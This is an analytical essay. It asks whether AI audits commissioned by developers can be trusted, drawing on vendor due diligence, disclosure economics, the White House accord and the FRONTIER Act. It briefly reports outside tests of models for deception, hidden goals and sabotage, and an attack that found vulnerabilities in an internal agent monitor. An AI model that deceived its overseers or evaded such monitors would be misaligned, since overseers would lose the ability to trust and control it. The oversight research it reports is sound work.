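# Reverse due diligence as a model for AI audits: can an audit the developer commissions before release be trusted, and who bears the cost of its findings?

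## What seller-commissioned due diligence is, and what it would mean for an AI model

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes of a company before paying for it. In seller-commissioned due diligence, before offering the company for sale, the owner hires an outside firm to examine it as a buyer would. The companies that build the most capable AI models now do something that looks similar when they bring in outside organisations to test a model before releasing it. How far the comparison holds depends on how the procedure works in a company sale, and on who takes the buyer's place when nobody is buying a company.

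The sale of Creed Catering Supplies, a family-owned food wholesaler in Cheltenham, England, is an ordinary example. Dave Hilton, a partner at the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, which ran the sale, described it for ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. His team cut a list of 50 possible buyers to ten and then to three, and then released a due diligence report that Deloitte had prepared on the sellers' side. The eventual buyer, the food distribution group Kitwave, had KPMG carry out its own due diligence, so two of the world's largest accounting firms examined the same regional wholesaler, one for each side. The sale closed in October 2024. Hilton puts the initial price at £61 million, while Asian Trader's *Kitwave acquires South of England wholesaler* gives £60 million, for a business with revenues of £130.2 million. Both say the buyer would pay up to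 £10 million more over two years if the business performed well.

### The procedure

Two best-practice guidelines from ICAEW set out the steps in detail. *Financial Due Diligence* (2024), written by PwC, covers earnings, cash and debts. *Commercial Due Diligence* (2025), written by KPMG and Luminii Consulting, covers the company's market, its customers and the plausibility of its business plan. All three firms sell this kind of work, so the guidelines are better evidence of how practitioners think it should be done than of how often it is done that way.

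The work begins with an engagement letter, the contract between the seller and the examining firm. The firm can recommend a scope, but under ICAEW's financial guideline the client is ultimately responsible for the scope, including any omissions. If an unexpected discovery requires a change in scope, the parties add an addendum. The fee must not depend on the outcome of the sale, because a firm that earns more when the deal closes has a reason to overlook problems that could stop it.

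The scope is hard to set because the seller does not yet know who the buyer will be. The convention, set out in ICAEW's commercial guideline, is to cover roughly what a typical buyer would request if it were commissioning the report. In practice, this makes the report broader in scope than most buyers' own investigations. A financial report will cover trading results by product and region, earnings excluding one-off items, debts and debt-like items, and the cash tied up in day-to-day operations. The convention matters for trust because it gives outsiders a standard for judging the scope. A seller who left out the pension fund, for example, would have to explain why a typical buyer would not have asked about it.

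The seller's own examiner gets much better access than a buyer's. The firm normally has full access to records and managers, in some businesses down to individual transactions, while bidders get only what the seller chooses to release, in stages. The firm can also see material too sensitive for bidders, such as customer names or prices, and present it in anonymised form until there is a final purchaser. Some rules protect the firm's independence from its client. It is not allowed to help prepare the figures it will examine, so a seller whose records are in poor order has to hire a separate team for that. The firm should also choose which customers it interviews, and if the seller chose them, the firm should disclose that in its report.

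Even with full access, the firm usually does not verify figures against invoices and bank statements. It works from management's information, reconciles it to any audited accounts, and looks for inconsistencies. Both guidelines state that the result is not an audit in the accountants' sense and carries no formal opinion.

The firm next shows a draft to the company's managers for comment, and senior managers sign a letter confirming that the information in it is accurate. The seller can probably pressure the firm most easily at this stage. The procedure is meant to let managers correct errors such as a wrong revenue figure, but they may use the same set of comments to ask for a gentler paragraph about a departing customer. The safeguard is the firm's professional duty, under ICAEW's commercial guideline, not to issue a report that contains anything misleading or omits something whose absence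 would mislead. The guideline also names two pressures that need particular care when the seller is the client: advocacy, where the examiner slides into arguing the client's case, and familiarity, where the examiner has grown too close to the client to doubt it.

In an auction, the seller typically releases the report to bidders shortlisted after a round of non-binding offers. They accept in writing, or by clicking through a notice in the online data room, that they read it at their own risk. They can usually question the firm that wrote it. Only the eventual buyer gets a reliance letter, in which the firm accepts a duty to that buyer.

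The buyer still makes its own check. *Vendor Due Diligence Reports* (2015), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes that check as "confirmatory" where it would otherwise have been comprehensive, and ICAEW likewise expects the seller's report to reduce the buyer's work without replacing it. *Reverse Due Diligence*, an entry in the online dictionary Divestopedia, says instead that the seller's report usually will not reduce what a buyer requires, though it may make the buyer's work more efficient. The examining firm commonly accepts a duty to the buyer in Europe but rarely does in the United States, where buyers put more weight on what their own advisers find. The guidelines do not claim a causal link, but one would expect this pattern if buyers check more for themselves when the examining firm accepts no duty to them.

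### What "reverse" means

"Reverse due diligence" has two meanings. Divestopedia lists it as a synonym of "vendor", "seller" and "sell-side" due diligence, but also uses it for a seller's investigation of the buyer. Komninakidis (2024), in *Reverse Due Diligence*, uses the second meaning, where the seller checks whether the buyer can pay, what it plans to do with the business, and how it has treated companies it bought before. In *Seller Due Diligence*, the lawyers Cowell and Triana (2024) recommend such a check when the buyer's promises will matter after closing. Creed's owners had that kind of reason to investigate Kitwave, because up to £10 million depended on the next two years.

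Firmex, whose website carries advice for owners preparing to sell, uses "vendor due diligence" for a review that produces a report for prospective buyers, and "reverse due diligence" for one whose results the seller keeps confidential. Below, "seller-commissioned due diligence" covers both. The first is the shared form and the second is the confidential form. Investigations of the buyer are not discussed further.

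An owner who commissions the confidential form has good reason to want bad news. Cowell and Triana say its purpose is to find whatever might put buyers off while the owner can still repair it, because a buyer who finds the problem first will delay the deal and push the price down. The stock-exchange operator Euronext recommends a short "red flag" report for much the same purpose. A flattering report would therefore waste the owner's money. But outsiders cannot read the report and may not know it exists, so they have to trust the owner to fix or disclose the faults it finds rather than get better at explaining them away.

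When the seller shares the report, outsiders can read it, but the seller is then paying for a document that is also supposed to help the sale. L.E.K. Consulting's page *Vendor Due Diligence* offers help with crafting "a compelling investment thesis and narrative" and, in the same list, early identification of potential deal-breakers. The page doesn't prove that anyone has distorted a finding, but it illustrates the advocacy problem, because the firm sells persuasion and examination as a single service.

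One report can serve both purposes. Firmex describes a company that was recovering from a bad period and wanted new lenders or investors. The report it commissioned supported management's claim that many recent expenses were one-offs, but also uncovered a debt-like item that would have become a difficult point in negotiations. Management had an explanation ready before anyone asked. This anecdote comes from an article promoting the practice, and it doesn't show how often an examiner finds such an item and agrees to leave it out.

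### From a company to an AI model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed source for the AI half of the comparison. It defines a "frontier" AI system as one that is general-purpose and performs no more than a year behind the best available. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a system or significantly extends what one can do, not one that builds products on somebody else's model. The paper reserves the word "audit" for rigorous work based on deep access to non-public information. Much of current practice would fall short of that, so this report uses "commissioned audit" more loosely, to mean any outside assessment of a model or developer for which the developer chooses the assessor and agrees the terms, whether or not the developer pays.

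The assessors mostly test what a model can do. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work in biology and carry out cyberattacks. In its questionnaire answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government AI safety institutes among its testers, along with the private organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For o3, the testers received early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) and then the launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, hidden pursuit of its own goals, and sabotage.

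Assessors also test safeguards, the filters and monitors meant to catch a model doing harm. A staff member at the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing before release sometimes changes the product. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch.

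A third kind of work involves less testing and more reading. The developer writes a report arguing that a risk is acceptable, and an outsider criticises the argument. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. The reviewers had passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Accountants work in a similar way, starting from management's account and probing it.

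Set side by side, the parts line up like this:

| In a company sale | In an AI release | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Developer | Well. Each knows its product better than any outsider does, and each can choose who examines it. |
| Buyer | Customers and the public | **Worst fit.** The public signs no contract and cannot decline the deal. |
| Sale | Release | Loosely. A sale closes once, while a developer may use a model internally before release and alter it afterwards. |
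| Price | Permission or trust | Loosely. A buyer can take the cost of a flaw off the price, but trust has no such unit. |

The problem in the second row concerns members of the public more than customers. A bank choosing between two models is much like a bidder: it can read what the developer publishes, ask questions, negotiate a contract and go to a competitor. Someone whose hospital suffers a cyberattack that a model made easier had no part in any such deal. In a sale, the seller commissions a credible report because a sceptical buyer will otherwise pay less or leave, and the buyer has its own accountants to check it. Brundage and colleagues describe people outside the AI companies as bearing risks that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. If that is right, the pressure to keep the report honest is much weaker in the AI case, and it comes mainly from customers, whose interests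 only partly overlap with the public's.

The comparison between selling a company and releasing a model is also weak because a model can pose risks before release, whereas a business rarely becomes dangerous to strangers while its owner is still deciding whether to sell. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The assessment covered the most capable models each company was using internally during a fixed window of dates, and was not tied to any launch. An audit conducted only when a developer is about to release a model would miss risks of this kind.

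The comparison still holds for confidentiality. Developers often have good reasons to keep details of their models secret, but this need not rule out serious outside examination. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to potential acquirers, financial auditors and others under controlled terms. The developer's training methods raise the same practical problem as the wholesaler's customer list, and people who buy and sell companies have worked out ways of handling it.

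### Candour, reliability and control

Whether an audit can be trusted depends on its candour and its reliability, which need to be assessed separately. Candour means that the auditor reports what it found, including what the developer would rather not hear. Reliability means that the auditor had the access, time and skill to find what was there.

An audit's reliability and its candor are separate. Suppose an assessor gets four days with a model, looks for dangerous help with cyberattacks, finds none, and publishes both the result and the time it had. A month after release, users get working attack code out of the model with a way of phrasing requests that took them two weeks to develop. The audit was candid about its limits, but its result was not reliable. Suppose another assessor has three months, full access and interviews with staff, and establishes that a safeguard fails on one dangerous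 request in twenty. That finding is reliable, but the audit is not candid, because its public summary describes the safeguard as performing well overall and the failure rate appears only in an appendix for the developer.

The accountants' procedure has the same split. An honest firm that works from management's figures without checking invoices can write a careful report on a business whose managers forged the sales. The guidelines make the report state its scope, its sources and the access the firm had, so that readers can judge how far to rely on it. This is candid, but it only helps readers who can act on those limits. A buyer can send its own accountants to check, but a member of the public who learns that an assessor had four days cannot do the same.

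Control over an audit also has five parts: choosing the auditor, paying it, setting its scope and access, deciding what is published, and deciding what follows from a finding. A developer can hold some of these without the others. In the sale of a company, the seller chooses the firm, signs the scope and decides which bidders see the report. It usually pays as well, although A&O Shearman notes that a seller can make the winning bidder share the cost. The seller only partly controls what follows from a finding, because it can choose whether to repair a fault, but the buyer decides whether to buy and at what price.

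A developer that commissions an audit may hold all five powers unless a law or contract takes one away. Brundage and colleagues find that standards for such work are still at an early stage, that contracts are written case by case and rarely made public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In an uncontrolled audit, at the other extreme, the developer cannot decide the assessor, the scope, the access or the publication. Even then, there may be no one who can make the developer act on what the assessor finds.

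Arguments about auditors' independence tend to focus on who pays. Payment does matter, mostly for candour, because an auditor that hopes for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The choice of auditor also affects candour, since a developer can hire a firm that has been lenient before. Scope and access affect how reliable the findings are, however candid the auditor is. Control over publication determines whether candid findings reach anyone outside the company. So an assessor funded entirely by charitable grants still cannot test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access, and the developer can give access to a different assessor next time.

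## The case for audits that the developer commissions

A developer that fully controls an audit may still have selfish reasons to want an honest one. The case for commissioned audits starts from those reasons, so it doesn't require the developer to care about the public, only to expect that somebody will eventually find a serious flaw.

Some invented figures show when a developer gains from commissioning an audit. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that a new model has a serious flaw the audit would catch. Repairing the flaw before release costs $2 million. If outsiders find it after release, the developer loses $40 million in emergency work, departing customers and lawsuits. If there is an 80% chance that outsiders find the flaw, skipping the audit costs $6.4 million on average, while the audit and any repair cost $1.4 million, so the developer should commission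 the audit. If that chance is only 10%, skipping the audit costs $800,000 on average, and the developer saves money by not auditing.

The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that users and attackers will find quickly, such as a safeguard that fails when someone rephrases a request. It is much weaker for flaws that nobody could trace back to the model. The $40 million also covers only the developer's own losses, so it includes harm to third parties only if they can make the developer pay for it.

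### What a willing developer can offer

The second argument for these audits concerns access. Any customer can test a released model, but much of what an assessor would want to examine exists only inside the company. The most detailed industry account of this work is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices that the forum's members use or have considered. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the forum in 2023.

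In the forum's scheme, an outside assessor can do three jobs, one of which is to confirm the developer's own work. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability at autonomous AI research, the assessor can rerun the developer's tests. Reruns often turn up subtle problems, such as an error in how the developer ran the original test, a score that shifts with small changes in a prompt's wording, or a biased scoring method. The assessor can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. The assessor can also check the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision to release. A common mistake in that reasoning is to treat a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none.

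Assessors have two other jobs. They test the developer's claims with methods they choose themselves, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and they lend expertise the developer lacks. For example, biologists might design a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Most of this needs the developer's cooperation. To rerun a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. A version with little safety training, which a developer would be reckless to sell, may help the assessor find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A government could compel a company to hand these over, but its inspectors would still have to know what to ask for. A company that wants the inspection to succeed can point out odd results that nobody outside would have known about.

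Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces employee-like access for a team from METR, gives the developer's side of the argument. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to outside evaluators and have them publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also wants to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

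This would give assessors more access than the forum's report does. The forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer then has to judge what is necessary before the assessor has looked, which is awkward if the audit is meant to find something the developer has missed. An assessor with only the minimum can check the developer's existing claims, but is less likely to discover questions the developer should have asked.

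Some evidence suggests that assessors given deep access on the developer's terms can reach unwelcome conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and published that view. One review can't establish how assessors behave in general, or what METR would have done if the risk had looked high. Still, it counts against the idea that an assessor who depends on a developer for access will simply endorse the developer's account.

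The forum considers reviews of test design most valuable early in the process, when the developer can still change the tests. If an assessor points out in March that a biology test measures textbook knowledge, the developer may have a better test by April. A newspaper could make the same criticism after the launch and be just as correct, but by then people are using the model. A developer therefore has the same reason to want a blunt assessor, at least in private, as an owner who commissions the confidential form of due diligence.

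Finally, an assessor has its own reputation to protect. Suppose a firm has ten clients who pay equal fees, and one will leave unless the firm softens a finding. If the firm refuses, it keeps the other nine. If it softens the finding and the truth comes out, all ten leave. Softening the finding therefore earns more on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in ten. With three clients, that threshold rises to one in three.

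Frontier AI is closer to the case with three clients. There are only a handful of developers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this kind of assessment rigorously and securely. This shortage helps a good assessor, because a developer that dismisses it may struggle to find a replacement. But the assessor also has few possible clients, and its position is weaker because each one accounts for a large share of its work. A poor assessment is also less likely to be exposed when other experts can't see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers then have to rely on METR's reputation, and they have few ways to check whether it is deserved. Reputation may well restrain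 assessors, but in this market it is hard to tell how strongly.

### Why silence should give a seller away

The arguments so far explain why a developer might commission an honest audit, but not why it would publish a bad result. Economists answer that if a seller stays silent, buyers will infer that it is hiding something bad.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, established the argument. In a hypothetical market, products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every value. Each seller knows what its product is worth and can prove it at no cost. Sellers may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers pay a product's value if the seller proves it, and otherwise pay the average value of all the products whose sellers stay silent.

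If no seller discloses, buyers pay 50. A seller whose product is worth 90 loses 40 by staying silent, so it discloses, as does every other seller whose product is worth more than 50. The remaining products are worth between 0 and 50, so buyers now pay 25 for them. A seller whose product is worth 40 was willing to stay silent when the price was 50, but not at 25.

| Price of a silent product | Sellers who now gain by disclosing | Values still silent afterwards |
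|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | 25 to 50 | 0 to 25 |
| 12.50 | 12.50 to 25 | 0 to 12.50 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.50 | 0 to 6.25 |

The process continues until the only seller left has a worthless product, so disclosure makes no difference to it. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers disclose even though no law requires it, because each wants to avoid being mistaken for one with a slightly worse product. If AI releases worked like this, the public would learn an audit's result even if the developer had full control over publication, because customers would treat an unpublished audit as a terrible one.

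The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the sellers in the model can't lie, because anyone can verify what they disclose. In an AI release, the auditor is supposed to provide that guarantee. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect publication once an auditor is trustworthy, but it doesn't establish that an auditor chosen by the developer is trustworthy.

Disclosure also has to be free. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed what happens when it isn't. Suppose proving a product's value costs the seller 10, perhaps because the proof reveals something useful to competitors. Sellers whose products are worth less than 20 will stay silent. Those products are worth 10 on average, so buyers pay 10 for them, and a seller whose product is worth exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it discloses or not. AI developers have secrets that competitors would like, so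 some silence is innocent, and buyers can't treat all of it as an admission of the worst.

### When buyers don't know that a report exists

A further assumption, that buyers know the seller has the information, matters even more for seller-commissioned due diligence. Dye (1985) removed that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, investors can't tell which managers have information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

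Suppose the same market has 400 sellers, 100 of whom have never commissioned a report. These 100 have nothing to publish, and their products are worth 50 on average. The other 300 have reports and can choose whether to publish them. In equilibrium, they publish if their product is worth more than 33⅓ and otherwise stay silent. The silent group then contains the 100 sellers with no report and 100 with bad reports, whose products are worth 16⅔ on average. Buyers pay the average value for the whole group, which is 33⅓. A seller whose report shows a value of 5 therefore gets 33⅓, because even buyers who reason perfectly can't tell that seller from the rest of the group.

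If an assessor examines a model under a confidentiality agreement, the developer can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing had a bad result or never arranged an assessment. A bidder can at least ask whether a report exists and insist on a contractual promise that the answer is true, but someone affected by an AI model has no contract in which to ask.

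Secrecy about whether a report exists is thus a separate problem from secrecy about its contents, and it may be easier to solve. If only one seller in nine lacked a report, the cut-off would fall from 33⅓ to 25. If every seller had one and buyers knew it, unravelling would return in full. In principle, a rule requiring every developer to have an audit and announce its completion could lead developers to disclose their results even if publication were not required.

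That depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) gives reason to doubt that they do. In its experiment, people played 45 rounds in pairs, with partners and roles reassigned throughout. In each round, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true number, while senders earned more the higher the guess.

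The setup favoured unravelling because disclosure was free and the receiver knew that the sender had seen the number. The receiver therefore couldn't attribute silence to the sender's lack of information, as is possible in Dye's model. A receiver who reasoned as the theory predicts would have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and tended to withhold unfavourable ones. Without regular feedback on the true numbers, many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender was silent. Senders profited from this mistake. They lost 29 points if the receiver guessed 1 and earned 17 if the receiver guessed 2, so a sender whose number was 1 was 46 points better off when the receiver responded to silence by guessing 2 instead of 1. The senders also understood how receivers would respond, since their stated beliefs about this were accurate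 on average.

Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. A food company that buys a wholesaler every year might become more sceptical in the same way, because it learns after each purchase what the seller left out. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI. An omitted audit result may stay hidden for years, and when a model does cause harm, it may be unclear whether an earlier audit had found the problem. The market for AI models is very different from a laboratory game played with numbers from 1 to 5. Its large customers employ specialists, but real audits are also more complicated than a single number, which makes omissions harder to notice.

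### The White House Accord

Until recently, an AI company that published no audit might well not have commissioned one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a step towards changing that for six companies. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as one page long and deliberately light-touch.

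webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways;
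- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

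The September text had no dates. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates for some of the pledges, which are still voluntary. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

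These dates are useful under Dye's model. From January, outsiders should be able to assume that each of the six has an auditor, so a company will find it harder to explain its silence by claiming it never asked for an audit. But Stan also points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company with a bad report can look like one whose auditor is still working. A completion date, with a public notice that the auditor had met it, would remove that excuse without exposing trade secrets.

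The accord also doesn't define "independent", though it applies the word to the auditor, the assessments and the board committee. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. The scope of the audit is ambiguous too. An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended is measuring them against the company's own intentions, so a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. Under the December wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like a broader job. A company could reasonably claim to have met its commitment under either reading.

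Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord requires independent assessments without specifying what counts as independence, who is qualified to make the assessments, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and neither customers nor regulators would know how much to trust them. She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design.

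That example is close to current practice. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who design tests for a developer's internal use, and others who confirm that a developer's tests are sound. Each job is sensible on its own, but an organisation that did both for the same developer would be checking its own work. The accord has no equivalent of the accountants' rule against examining figures they helped to prepare.

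Desai has a commercial interest in the question because she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. The remedies she proposes include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These rules would probably bring her firm business and keep out some competitors. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and anyone can check it against the text.

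The natural reply is that voluntary practice has to come before standards. Nobody can write a good standard for a test until someone has run it well, and a bad standard could commit every developer to a method that stops working with the next generation of models. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that prescribed standards for this work didn't exist, and that assessors' methods differed so much that their results were hard to compare. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a signatory, similarly called the accord only "a start", and in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) another signatory, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, calls it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Both spoke before Desai published her criticism. The accord itself leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

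This reply is persuasive about test methods. Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a model would help with a biological weapon, and an official procedure written today could be obsolete within a year. Even here, the forum takes a more moderate position than "practice first" and wants evaluation science and practice to advance in parallel with longer-term standards.

The reply is much less persuasive about independence. Deciding whether an auditor may own shares in the company it audits, or review controls it helped to build, doesn't require a better science of evaluation. Desai notes that her profession has spent decades developing standards of independence for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic has already set part of such a standard for itself in its October statement, which requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The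 six signatories could have agreed on at least that in September. As things stand, a company could hire a firm that designed its safeguards to assess whether they operate as intended, and report on 31 December that it had met the deadline.

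## The case for letting developers hire only state-licensed auditors

One way to stop a developer from hiring the firm that designed its safeguards is to let it hire only auditors licensed by the government. The developer would still choose its auditor and pay the fee, but the government could revoke the licence of an auditor that did poor work. Supporters call these licensed auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

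*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the idea, names its main proponents. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that governments license and hold to safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls his version "private governance" and compares it with bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Under the scheme in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it has less to gain from the scheme than the firms that would sell the audits.

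Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that any detailed rule officials write will soon be outdated. Suppose a law treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 60% on a particular biology test. Two years later, every new model scores 95%, including the harmless ones, and the legislature has to pass another law to change the test. If the law instead specifies an outcome, such as no serious help with biological weapons, licensed auditors can replace the test themselves. They work closer to the technology than an agency does, and an auditor with outdated methods should lose clients to one with better methods.

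This doesn't remove the officials' ignorance entirely, because someone in government still has to decide whether a verifier's methods are good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and how little agreement there is about the key risks. Supporters can reply that judging a method is easier than inventing one, especially for an official who can compare how several verifiers approach similar models. That seems right, but the official would be comparing methods rather than results. A medical board can count how many of a surgeon's patients died, but catastrophes caused by AI should be too rare for anyone to rank verifiers that way.

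### A licence under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed text is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Fathom (2026) welcomed it the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

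Only "very large" developers must hire an IVO. A developer is very large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous 36 months, has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The duty starts a year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer meets these criteria, whichever is later.

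A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe and check repairs, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

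The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Mitigation is acceptable when it is adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model because one expects it to speed up drug discovery and the other doesn't. Hadfield's argument depends on the government setting the outcome, but this definition leaves much of that decision to the verifier.

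An IVO assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. This is a broader test than the one in the White House accord, which is whether controls operate as intended. An IVO could therefore reject a filter that works exactly as designed. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally, so it isn't tied to a launch. The developer must give the IVO access to the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work.

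The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. In a company sale, managers comment on a draft before any bidder sees the report. The bill doesn't ban showing the developer a draft, so a developer could still informally press the IVO to change its findings, but the developer can't keep the final version from the Under Secretary.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended repairs, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that.

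None of this requires a developer to get a favourable report before release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for rejecting a recommended repair. The Under Secretary's regulations, which are supposed to cover when corrective action is mandatory, could be stricter. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

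The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if it breaks its other duties. It also loses the licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless it shows that it identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't carry out.

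That exception may be the bill's best protection for candour. An IVO that writes down an unwelcome finding is safer than one that keeps quiet, even if the developer ignores the finding. The threat of revocation also has to be the main thing keeping IVOs careful, because the bill largely protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. Limiting liability may therefore attract more evaluators, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

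### What a developer gains by passing

Under the bill, a favourable report would not protect a developer from lawsuits. OpenAI still supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers would benefit whether or not their reports were favourable, because the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on them, and one federal audit is less burdensome than several state ones.

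Connecticut has already enacted a smaller scheme as part of a broad AI law. OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which the legislature's research office wrote before the governor signed the law, describes a pilot programme that would run from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five IVOs. A developer that takes part can use its verification as evidence if sued for personal injury or property damage, but only if the verification covered that harm. It can't use the evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required repair, or if the state is taking action against it.

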